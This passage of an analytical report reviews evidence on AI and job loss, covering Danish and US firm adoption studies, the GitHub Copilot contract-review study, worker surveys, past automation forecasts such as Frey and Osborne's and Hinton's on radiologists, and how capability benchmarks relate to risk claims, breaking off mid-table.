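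Researchers can avoid exposure scores by tracking the occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers in each occupation. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab have done this with the Current Population Survey, reasoning that any major disruption would change those shares. In October 2025 they found no unusual change since ChatGPT's release. The Brookings review reports that the mix has changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

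This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval across the economy up to that point, and errors in exposure scores cannot affect it. But it is a poor test for harm to a small group. If young workers in exposed jobs would normally make up 4 per cent of the workforce, a 19 per cent shortfall among them amounts to less than 1 per cent of the workforce. The comparison with computers also offers limited reassurance, because computers eventually changed or eliminated many office jobs without causing a sudden break in the figures.

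A null result may mean only that the data contain too little information. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examines a published index that compares growth in hiring for AI skills with growth in all hiring. Across European countries, employment growth was about 0.5 percentage points lower where the index was one standard deviation higher. But most of the evidence came from two or three countries, and the smallest effect the analysis could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times the size of the estimated one.

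The index has a more basic flaw too, because it rises both when firms hire more people with AI skills and when they hire fewer people without them. In a recession that spared AI specialists, the index would rise while employment fell, even if AI had displaced nobody.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Another way to estimate lost hiring is to compare employment with its past trend. In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

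The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used and on which jobs count as white-collar. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a gap twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He projected employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services through 2026 at its 2015–2019 growth rate of 1.9 per cent a year. Actual employment was about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below that projection.

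Those figures imply about 37.5 million jobs on the trend line, compared with an actual 34.5 million. If the assumed growth rate since 2019 were 1.3 per cent a year instead of 1.9, the gap would shrink to about 1.5 million. One reason to expect slower growth even without AI is that unemployment was falling from 2015 to 2019, which allowed firms to add jobs faster than the workforce grew. That cannot continue indefinitely.

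A trend comparison does not include a group less exposed to AI that would show what else changed, so the gap from the trend reflects everything that slowed white-collar hiring after 2019. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists three causes: firms correcting their pandemic overhiring, streamlining their operations, and automating work, including with AI. It does not report how many jobs each cause accounts for.

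The timing does not show that AI caused the decline either. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in these industries peaked in November 2022 and was 1.9 per cent lower by early 2026, even though their output kept growing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so it cannot have caused the turning point. Successful automation could explain how firms produced more with fewer people, but so could earlier overhiring, if firms then stopped replacing people who left. Telling the two apart requires knowing which firms used AI and whether they hired fewer people than similar firms that did not.

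## Firms that adopt AI and reports of jobs lost to it

Researchers can link Danish records of individual workers' pay and hours to surveys of who uses AI. This lets them compare users with non-users directly, instead of inferring AI use from an occupation's exposure score. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) did this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, using surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. These include accountants, software developers and customer support specialists, according to the data blog FlowingData (2025). Most employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots, and many had set up their own models.

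Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent (about 22 minutes in a 37-hour week). A later version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* covers a longer period and rules out effects larger than 2 per cent after two years. The result was the same for heavy users, early adopters, early-career jobs and workplaces that had invested substantially in AI.

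These estimates are precise, but a small average loss can include severe losses for a few workers. If one in a hundred chatbot users lost all their earnings and the others lost nothing, average earnings would fall by 1 per cent, which the two-year estimate does not rule out. Comparing workers also misses people whom firms decided not to hire. Humlum and Vestergaard partly address this by comparing workplaces too, since a workplace that stops recruiting should record fewer hours.

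The newest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), reports that most employers in the exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, but earnings and hours had still not measurably changed. A University of Chicago summary of the paper reports that employers have mainly reorganised tasks, adding work such as overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems. Workers who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations, though too few moved to affect average earnings. The study covers chatbots that workers use, so it is weaker evidence about systems that answer a customer before a representative is involved.

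### How researchers identify an adopter

Studies of American firms have more conflicting results, partly because researchers define adoption differently. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its operations. They used résumés from 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms to track junior and senior employment from 2015 to 2025.

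Junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell sharply relative to other firms from the first quarter of 2023, according to the abstract published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). Most of the decline came from slower hiring. However, the decline began months before companies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, and few firms could have handed much junior work to AI so soon. Some firms may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or for unrelated reasons.

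A job advert for an AI integrator is good evidence that a firm takes AI seriously, but many firms only buy AI subscriptions for their staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger count those firms as non-adopters. If subscriptions also reduce junior hiring, their comparison of adopters with non-adopters understates AI's effect.

Spending records give nearly the opposite result. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) used card and bill payments made through the finance company Ramp to measure AI spending at 21,559 US firms. The heaviest spenders increased employment by roughly 10 per cent after adopting AI, and entry-level headcount by 12 per cent. Firms that spent little showed no significant change. Two of the three researchers work at Ramp, but a more basic problem is that a firm with growing sales can afford both more AI and more staff.

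### Why adopters differ from other firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had hoped that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would help establish causes, but they cite four difficulties from Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026): firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms act before they adopt, and one firm's adoption affects others.

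Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't gives a biased estimate of its effect on hiring if something else influences both adoption and hiring. Remote work may be one such factor. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that remote work makes firms more likely to invest in staff with generative AI skills, and makes particular jobs within a firm more likely to use generative AI. If remote work also discourages firms from hiring juniors, as Lambert and Schindler argue, adopters would hire fewer juniors than other firms even if AI had no effect.

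When firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI, comparing hiring before and after they adopt it can miss the effect. Suppose a call centre normally hires ten representatives a month. In January it cuts this to five because it plans to install an AI system in July, and it continues at five after July. A researcher who compares the six months before installation with the six months after will find no change, even though the call centre halved its hiring because of AI.

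Effects on competitors can even make AI appear to create jobs when it reduces total employment. Suppose two firms employ 100 representatives each. One adopts AI, lowers its prices and wins customers from the other. It grows to 105 representatives while its rival shrinks to 85. The adopter's employment growth is 20 percentage points higher than the non-adopter's, but the two firms together have lost ten jobs. The growth among Ramp's heaviest spenders could include jobs gained by taking customers from competitors.

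### Copilot and the timing of contract reviews

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) makes the best attempt to account for firms choosing whether to adopt AI. It studies GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests and explains code, at 5,414 firms that together employ 38 per cent of US programmers. All the firms already stored their code on GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Dillon works for Microsoft's research division.

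GitHub's large customers have regular contract reviews, which bring together the legal, security and purchasing staff who must approve new software, so buying Copilot at a review was easier than starting a separate approval process. The firms had set their review dates before Copilot's launch in January 2023, so an early date was unlikely to reflect a plan to hire fewer programmers. Raymond and Dillon therefore compared firms that had reached their first review after the launch with firms still waiting for theirs.

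The table compares this method with two simpler ones, applied to the same firms.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Around each firm's own adoption date | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Eventual adopters and other firms, before and after November 2022 | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms past their review and firms still waiting, after 12 months | −7.6% | −1.6% (not significant) |

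With the simpler methods, AI appears to have reduced hiring but increased employment. Both results largely reflect the boom of 2021, when firms that later adopted AI hired unusually fast. Their hiring then fell back, but they kept the people they had recruited, so their headcount stayed high. A researcher studying these firms could therefore report either harm or benefit, depending on whether they measured hiring or employment.

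The 7.6 per cent fall is the effect of reaching a review, and many firms that reached one did not buy Copilot. To estimate the effect of Copilot itself, Raymond and Dillon divided the change in hiring by the change in adoption. For example, if reviews lead 20 of 100 equally large firms to adopt, and hiring across all 100 falls by 6 per cent, then hiring at those 20 firms must have fallen by 30 per cent, assuming the whole fall occurred there. In the study, reviews raised adoption by about 19 percentage points after a year, and quarterly technical hiring fell by an estimated 29 per cent at the firms that adopted because of a review.

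That estimate is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent. The 7.6 per cent fall is more precise, though only just statistically significant. The number of workers leaving did not clearly change, but the data are consistent with a rise of up to about 12 per cent.

Several checks support the view that Copilot caused the fall in technical hiring. Contract reviews before the launch had no effect on technical hiring, so annual budgeting is unlikely to explain the later fall. Reviews after the launch did not reduce the hiring of accountants, although a general freeze on office jobs should have. Firms also posted fewer technical vacancies but took no longer to fill them, which suggests that they wanted fewer people, not that they struggled to find them.

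The results also show that an occupation's exposure score may not reflect changes within the occupation. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate the share of coding in each technical role. Hiring fell mainly in roles that were both junior and heavy in coding. Neither junior roles overall nor coding-heavy roles overall had reliably larger falls. At the firms that adopted AI because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The experienced recruits were also better qualified, with about 1.3 more years of potential experience.

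Even when a fall in hiring can be credibly attributed to AI adoption, it does not show that AI did the work new recruits would have done. Raymond and Dillon note that managers may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do soon. Their study also cannot measure the effect on jobs across the economy, because the programmers these firms did not hire may have found work elsewhere. It covers the first year after adoption and ends in June 2025, before most of the coding agents that firms now use were available.

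### What businesses report

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a national US Census Bureau survey of firms from November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting, and that firms expected this to reach 22 per cent within six months. Weighted by employment, the 18 per cent figure rises to 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent used it.

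Firms that adopted AI often used it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues report that 57 per cent of adopters used it in three or fewer functions. Two-thirds of firms used it to assist with tasks, while only 2 per cent reported reducing employment because of it. Because the 2 per cent figure counts firms rather than jobs, a few large employers could cut many jobs without raising it much. Firms may also not count positions they never opened as reductions.

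In the same survey, firms that had built AI into their business functions or invested in it operationally tended to have falling employment, although few firms reported cuts. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not associated with falling employment once the researchers accounted for these deeper kinds of adoption. This is consistent with AI displacing people when a firm reorganises around it, but struggling firms may also be quicker to reorganise.

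*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports much wider adoption, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of firms used some form of AI, but more than nine in ten reported no material effect on employment so far. The higher adoption rate probably reflects a broader question and fewer very small firms in the sample.

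On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. At a firm with 1,000 employees, that would be seven jobs, few enough to cut by not replacing people who leave. Employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, also found that executives expected small overall job losses in the near term. Larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones were more likely to expect growth in technical jobs. A third of organisations expect AI to reduce their workforce within a year, according to the 2026 AI Index, as reported by the trade publication CIO Dive. That figure counts organisations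 that expect any reduction, so it is compatible with small overall losses. If all firms were the same size, and a third of them cut 2 per cent of their staff while the rest made no cuts, total employment would fall by about 0.7 per cent.

### Who can say why a job was lost

A manager who dismisses a customer service representative knows more about the reasons than the representative does, but may not know what would have happened without AI. Suppose a call centre has lost some customers and would have cut 60 jobs because of that. Its new AI system also handles work that once took 40 people, so the centre cuts 100 jobs in total. AI caused 40 of the losses, but nobody can say which 40 people lost their jobs to it. The company could truthfully cite either AI or the lost customers in all 100 dismissal letters.

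Companies also have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI. Brookings points out that investors and others keep asking chief executives how AI will make their companies more efficient, which encourages executives to credit AI for decisions they made for other reasons. Blaming AI is also less embarrassing than admitting that the company hired too many people after the pandemic. Even a careful count of layoffs will reflect these explanations if it is based on company announcements.

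Companies may also understate AI's role in layoffs. Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse (NationofChange, 2026), so a company worried about its reputation or a dispute with its staff may prefer to call layoffs caused by AI a restructuring.

Layoffs that accompany an AI strategy are especially hard to interpret. The software company Intuit announced layoffs affecting 17 per cent of its workforce while increasing its focus on AI, according to a Reuters report relayed by Konduparty in the American Bazaar. AI may now do some of the work, or the company may be cutting its wage bill to pay for AI development. Both would count as displacement under the definition used here if the jobs would otherwise have survived. But if the cuts pay for AI, the people dismissed may not be the ones whose tasks AI can do, and their exposure scores would be a poor guide to their risk of losing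 their jobs.

Surveys of workers don't rely on employers' explanations. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 US workers between 30 July and 4 August 2026 (Dixon, *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*). About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI (Dixon 2026, *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*). That is about 38 people, so sampling error alone makes any figure from roughly 2 to 4 per cent plausible.

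When an event is this rare, a few mistaken answers can make up most of the reported cases. Suppose that 1 per cent of workers have lost a job to AI and another 2 per cent wrongly blame AI for losing one. The survey would show 3 per cent, but two-thirds of those reports would be wrong. Workers can also be unaware that AI played a part in their dismissal if their employer never mentions it. Freelancers may have even less information, because clients can stop sending work without explanation. Konduparty mentions a freelance writer in New Jersey who recently lost work and believes that AI may have contributed.

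Like other surveys of workers, Dixon's probably leaves out people who lost a job to AI and have not found another. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a separate poll for the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, 41 per cent of unemployed respondents said AI had already had a negative effect on their field, according to NationofChange. These respondents did not necessarily lose their own jobs to AI, and people who cannot find work may be more likely to believe that their field is in trouble.

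Workers fear much more job loss than they have reported. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker saw a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The 3 per cent in Dixon's survey covers past losses, and AI is improving quickly, so that figure does not show that the fear is exaggerated.

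Surveys that ask people whether they have lost a job to AI cannot count those whom firms never hired. In Raymond and Dillon's study, a firm that made 55 technical hires a quarter would make about 39 after adopting Copilot, if the central estimate is right. The 16 people it no longer hires have not lost a job, so they could truthfully answer no. Some would have applied for vacancies that the firm never advertised. An applicant who is rejected might blame AI, but she cannot know whether the firm would have hired her without it.

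## What happened after earlier forecasts of job loss

Several well-known warnings about American jobs are now old enough to compare with employment records, which is the most direct test of how well they predicted job loss. Such forecasts can fail because the technology cannot do the work, firms do not adopt it as expected, or demand for the work grows. Some occupations shrank as predicted, but for reasons the forecasters had not given.

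### Jobs that could move abroad

Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, ranked 817 occupations by how easily firms could move the work to another country. He gave low scores to jobs that workers must do in a particular place or face to face, and high scores to jobs whose results can be sent electronically without losing quality. Computer programmers and data entry keyers scored 100. He estimated that firms could move 22 to 29 per cent of US jobs abroad, either already or within a decade or two. He said that only a fraction of these jobs would actually leave, that he was not estimating how many, and that his scores were not probabilities.

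Twelve years later, *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) matched Blinder's scores to census data on 414 occupations and found no relationship between offshorability and job growth. However, working from home had grown most in the occupations Blinder considered most offshorable. Firms had used the new communications technology largely to employ Americans at home.

Many jobs may still have gone abroad, because an occupation can lose work to other countries and grow at the same time. The number of US customer service representatives rose by 32 per cent between 2008 and 2018, although BLS says that offshoring of their work increased markedly. If demand for customer service had grown by 50 per cent and firms had sent 12 per cent of the work abroad, US employment would have risen by the same 32 per cent.

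Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, averaged Blinder's scores with a second offshorability index and found that the average explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in occupations' growth between 2010 and 2019. The second index gives higher scores to routine work, which computers were already replacing, so this weak relationship may not be due to offshoring at all.

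### Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two", counted from 2013, ends between 2023 and 2033, so the available checks are interim. In July 2022, BLS published a study of 27 occupations that writers on automation had cited as at risk. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 per cent for all jobs. The table shows eight of the 27 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation.

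| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change BLS projected, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Tax preparers | 99% | +2.9% | −9.7% |
| Loan officers | 98% | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +3.5% | +2.8% |
| Paralegals | 94% | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Retail salespeople | 92% | +8.3% | +0.5% |
| Freight and stock movers | 85% | −0.8% | +27.5% |
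| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | +12.9% | +8.9% |

Telemarketing jobs halved while paralegal jobs grew by 14 per cent, although both occupations had probabilities of automation above 90 per cent. The BLS study treats the 47 per cent figure as a forecast that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear over 20 years. That would require employment to fall by about a quarter each decade, and only 9 per cent of jobs in 1999 were in occupations that shrank at least that fast up to 2018. This is good evidence against the popular reading of the figure. It is weaker evidence against the scores, because Frey and Osborne did not predict how many jobs would disappear and the 27 occupations were not a representative sample of those they scored.

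Atalay tested the scores more directly. Occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated more likely to be automated grew more slowly between 2010 and 2019, and the scores explained 18.5 per cent of the variation in growth. BLS projections explained 25.6 per cent, and adding the scores to them explained another 8.3 per cent. The scores therefore had some predictive value. But they had a correlation of 0.79 with how routine each occupation was, so they may have predicted growth because older kinds of computerisation continued, rather than because machine learning arrived.

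### Occupations that shrank for other reasons

BLS attributes most of the past decline in telemarketing jobs to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which made it harder to reach people by telephone. Neither automates selling, so Frey and Osborne's forecast for telemarketers, which looks like their clearest success, may have come true mostly for another reason. BLS did not predict the decline. In 2010 it projected that telemarketing jobs would grow by 7 per cent over the next decade, but Atalay reports that they fell by almost half.

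Two of Blinder's top-ranked occupations also shrank sharply between 1999 and 2018. Employment of data entry keyers fell by 66 per cent, which BLS attributes to personal computers and digital data capture, not to offshoring. Employment of computer programmers fell by 56 per cent, and BLS considers offshoring an important cause. But between 2008 and 2018, while the number of programmers fell by 176,000, the number of software engineers working on applications rose by about 429,000. Some of the programmers' jobs may have been retitled or moved into software engineering.

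Job losses among journalists would be hard to predict from a task-based score. Frey and Osborne gave reporters only an 11 per cent probability of automation, but employment in news occupations fell by 28 per cent between 2008 and 2018. Established news outlets had lost readers and advertising to the internet, so they could afford fewer journalists, whether or not software could write the articles.

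These explanations come mostly from BLS analysts' research on each occupation, not from studies designed to separate causes. They still show why correctly predicting a decline is not enough to validate a score. For example, telemarketing jobs lost to caller ID are not evidence for a forecast that AI will replace telemarketers.

### Radiologists after ten years

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Chicago Booth Review, he expected deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, to do better than radiologists within five or perhaps ten years. He added that there were plenty of radiologists already.

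Ten years later, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Their uses include flagging urgent scans, measuring organs and helping to draft reports. The college also calls the shortage of radiologists a crisis, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. GlobeSt's *Why AI Won't Automatically Trigger a White-Collar Job Collapse* (2026) reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earn an average of $520,000, the second-highest of any medical specialty.

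Hinton was more accurate about capability than about jobs. By 2022, BLS could cite numerous papers in which AI matched or outperformed doctors at interpreting images. But reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and an ageing population needs more scans. Regulation and insurance rules also limit full automation even where the technology exists, according to GlobeSt. Slow adoption may be another reason his jobs forecast was less accurate, since the count of 500 products does not show how often hospitals use them.

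AI may have saved labour despite the shortage, since the backlogs might have been longer without it. BLS reports that radiologists' share of all US doctors fell from 4.35 per cent in 2016 to 4.26 per cent in 2019, although their number rose slightly, to 37,068. That share had been falling since 2010, so the decline is not good evidence of an AI effect.

Following Hinton's advice would have worsened the existing shortage of radiologists. The 1,208 training places offered in 2025 equal about 3 per cent of the radiologists who were treating patients in 2019, so each year without new trainees would eventually have left a gap of roughly that size.

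### Capability, adoption or demand

Some earlier forecasts overestimated what machines would soon be able to do. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, according to Chicago Booth Review. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years, according to Atalay. The number of truck drivers grew, although many writers had expected self-driving vehicles to replace them. Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) finds that their employment grew by over 15 percentage points more between 2014 and 2024 than US states had projected on average.

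A machine may also work but not be widely adopted. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that reportedly made 350 hamburgers an hour and would pay for itself within a year. Some writers concluded that fast-food employment could fall by 25 to 50 per cent by around 2030. According to BLS data, it grew by almost 30 per cent between 2008 and 2018, about twice as much as BLS had projected. The forecast date has not passed, but restaurants did not replace their staff as soon as a machine could make the food.

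Even when people adopt a technology, rising demand can outweigh the labour it saves. Machine translation improved greatly in the 2010s, yet the number of interpreters and translators rose by 49 per cent between 2008 and 2018, partly because more businesses needed translation. Those figures predate ChatGPT, so they do not show the effect of better translation software since then. US factory employment, by contrast, fell from 19.5 million in 1979 to 12.6 million in March 2026, according to GlobeSt, which argues that productivity gains eliminated jobs because demand was already saturated. Foreign competition also explains some of the decline.

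### Whether official projections beat a simple trend

A forecast is useful only if it does better than a simple rule. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that BLS correctly projected whether employment would grow or shrink between 2014 and 2024 for 19 of the 22 major occupational groups, or 86 per cent. Eighteen of the groups grew, so predicting growth for every group would have been right 82 per cent of the time. For detailed occupations, BLS compared its projections with the assumption that each occupation's share of employment would stay the same. Its projections were closer for 475 of 820 occupations, and their total error was about 7 per cent smaller.

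Massenkoff's *How predictable is job destruction?* (2025) tested the BLS projections more strictly by comparing them with past trends. According to Massenkoff and McCrory's summary, the projections usually got the direction right but added little to what extending existing trends would have predicted. The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026) reports that the third of occupations with the highest projected growth grew by an average of 57 per cent over two decades, compared with 12 per cent for the lowest third. The two findings are compatible because occupations that are already growing fast often keep growing, which both BLS and a simple trend line would predict.

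The Cleveland Fed found a clearer advantage for official projections when it compared them with trends for 647 occupations in 36 states between 2014 and 2024.

| Projection | Correlation with actual growth | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| National (BLS) | 0.23 | 28.2 points |
| State | 0.27 | 28.5 points |
| Trend from 2009 to 2014 | 0.04 | 34.7 points |

The trend was probably a weak benchmark here, because it covered only five years, starting in the aftermath of a recession, and figures for one occupation in one state can fluctuate widely. All three methods also had very large errors relative to average growth, which was only 8.3 per cent. A student choosing a career in Ohio should not put much weight on a projected difference of five percentage points between two occupations.

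All of these tests took place in a fairly calm period. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) found that the occupational mix changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period it measured, back to 1880. Extending past trends works best when little changes. BLS says its projections describe what would happen under stated assumptions and are not forecasts. One assumption is that technology will keep advancing at its past pace. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) accounts for AI and projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4 per cent, or 752,100, by 2035. But BLS generally makes such adjustments conservatively, when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. If AI causes a sharp break with the past, the projections are likely to reflect it late.

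### Forecasts that nobody can score

Many famous warnings cannot be judged right or wrong. Blinder estimated how many jobs firms could offshore, and Frey and Osborne estimated how many they could automate. Employment records don't measure either number, and both forecasts gave a window of ten years or more. Hinton gave a deadline but did not specify what doing "better than radiologists" would mean. He may have been right if it means finding tumours on a particular kind of scan, but he was wrong if it means doing the whole job.

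Vague wording is sometimes deliberate. Blinder left out the number of jobs that would actually move because he thought the evidence was too weak to support one. Newspapers and governments then supplied their own forecasts, and critics later tested a claim that Blinder had not made.

Even a precise forecast cannot be checked unless someone records the outcome. Blinder cites a forecast by Forrester Research, a consultancy, that the United States would lose about 3.4 million service jobs to offshoring by 2015. The forecast has a number and a date, but Blinder also noted that nobody really knew how many jobs had already gone abroad. Forecasts of jobs lost "to AI" have the same problem, because employment records do not include the causes of job losses.

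Some current forecasts are easier to check. Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years can be compared with an official statistic, though "could" means that a lower rate would not strictly refute it. Elon Musk's remark that "probably none of us will have a job" has no date. The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of predictions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, includes a forecast that the working week will be about two hours shorter by 2035. One of its forecasters, Ľuboš Saloky, expects total employment to fall by roughly 11 per cent by the same year, according to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Anyone can check these two forecasts against the data in 2035, but the data will not show how much of the change AI caused.

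### Whether the record applies to more capable AI

People who expect large job losses often reply that earlier failed forecasts are weak evidence about AI that can do most cognitive tasks. This reply is strong where the earlier forecast overestimated what machines could do. Simon's machines could not do the work, but AI now completes many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Radiology is also less reassuring than it looks, since radiologists kept their jobs partly because AI could not yet do some of their tasks.

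Offshoring is harder to dismiss as a precedent, because a skilled programmer in India could already do nearly everything that an American programmer did, for less pay. Yet Ozimek found that offshorable occupations grew as fast as others for a decade. Having cheaper workers available who could do the whole job was therefore not enough to make those occupations shrink as a group. But the supply of foreign workers is limited, and in 2007 Blinder mentioned reports that Indian firms were already short of skilled staff and that wages were rising as a result. A firm that wants more work from an AI system can instead run more copies of it, and the computing cost of doing so has been falling quickly.

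The record may be more useful for judging how fast jobs disappear once a technology can replace them. Patrick Molgaard, another forecaster quoted in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, argues that displacement may lag well behind capability. His example is photographic process workers, whose numbers took five years to halve after 2010, although digital cameras had made their main task effectively obsolete. One small occupation is weak evidence of how fast other jobs would disappear. The example also offers little reassurance, because Amodei has warned of the same rate of loss, half in five years, for entry-level white-collar jobs.

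## What capability tests can show about risk

Companies and governments also use capability evaluations to support risk claims, which describe how likely or how severe real harm from AI is. For example, if an AI system breaks into a simulated hospital network, it follows that patients are in danger only if several other conditions hold. The simulation must fairly sample the skills that an attack requires, and the system must be as successful against real hospitals. Someone must then use it to attack a hospital, or the system must attack without instructions. The hospital's defences must fail, and the break-in must do damage that staff cannot quickly repair.

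| From a test score to harm | From a feasible task to a lost job |
|---|---|
| The test is a fair sample of the capability | The listed tasks are a fair sample of the job |
| The capability holds outside the test | AI can handle real customers |
| Someone uses it, or the system acts unprompted | The firm finds AI worth paying for and adopts it |
| Defences fail | AI replaces representatives instead of assisting them |
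| Harm follows | Total demand for representatives' work falls |

Sampling is much the same problem in both cases, since a task list can omit the angry caller and a simulated network can omit the security team. Adoption differs more, because a call centre has to connect AI to its billing system and check the answers to avoid losing customers, while a criminal can ignore most mistakes. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Slow adoption in ordinary firms is therefore a poor guide to how soon criminals will use a new capability.

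### Where the comparison with jobs breaks down

Job loss depends mostly on how well AI performs on average, so a system that resolves one billing query in a hundred will not displace anybody. A system used for cyberattacks can do great harm even if it breaks into only one organisation in a hundred, because an attacker can try many. Against 300 organisations, it would succeed three times on average, and the chance of at least one success would be 95 per cent if the attempts were independent. The true chance is probably lower, because an organisation that detects an attack can warn the others.

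In cybersecurity, the risk from an AI model can rise or fall after a test even if the model stays the same, because defenders repair weaknesses when they learn of them and attackers look for new ones. The maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Billing queries, by contrast, do not get harder when AI becomes able to answer them.

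Waiting for outcome data is also more dangerous with cyberattacks than with job loss. A government that waits for payroll records can still help customer service representatives retrain, but when a cyberattack delays a patient's treatment, nobody can undo the harm. In early November 2026, the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of vulnerabilities found.

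High stakes reduce the evidence needed to justify a precaution, but they do not make the harm more likely. A $1 million safeguard that would prevent a $100 million loss is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. Acting early can also do harm. Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have worsened a shortage, and restricting AI's security capabilities can keep them from defenders as well as attackers.

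### What benchmarks leave undefined

The first step, inferring a capability from a score, is often weak even in published research. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out most of these, and 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

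About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent took all their test items from data that was easy to obtain, and another 27 per cent took some of them from such data. Relying on this data can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, mathematics exams taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so a good score on their questions does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

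Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 per cent offered evidence that they were valid. Two reviewers assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are less certain than they look. The review also excluded tests that companies released without peer review, so it is only indirect evidence about the tests behind today's risk claims.

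Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced with concepts such as democracy. They separate four levels, which apply equally well to exposure scores and tests of hacking.

| Level | Exposure score | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | How far AI could affect a job | How dangerous a model's hacking skills are |
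| Explicit definition | AI at least halves the time for a task, at equal quality | The model can attack well-protected targets without human help |
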